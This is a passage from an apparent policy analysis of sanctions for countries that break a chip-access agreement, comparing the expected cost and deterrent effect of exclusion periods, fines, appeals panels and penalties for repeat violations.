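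That comparison assumes members always carry out the punishment. They may be more willing to impose a penalty they know will end. If they imposed three years of exclusion only half the time, its expected cost would be $4.5 billion, compared with about $5.2 billion for the two-year path and the fine if they imposed those 90% of the time. These percentages are guesses, but the European governments' six-year wait before restoring sanctions on Iran suggests that very severe penalties tend to go unused.

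A quick way back for wrongly accused countries strengthens deterrence. In the earlier example of inspectors who flag 90% of cheats and 5% of honest members, immediate exclusion costing $18 billion deterred gains of up to $15.3 billion. If the panel reliably cleared innocent countries after three months, each would lose only $1.5 billion. Cheats would still face the full penalty, so the club could deter gains of up to $16.1 billion. Real panels will make mistakes, but an imperfect review could still help if it clears many more honest countries than cheats.

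The two-year path should apply only to a first violation. A country caught in a second secret run could face a larger fine and at least three years without access to new chips. ZTE had broken its first settlement and still got its supply back three months after the ban began. Restoring access that quickly to every repeat offender would encourage more repeat violations.
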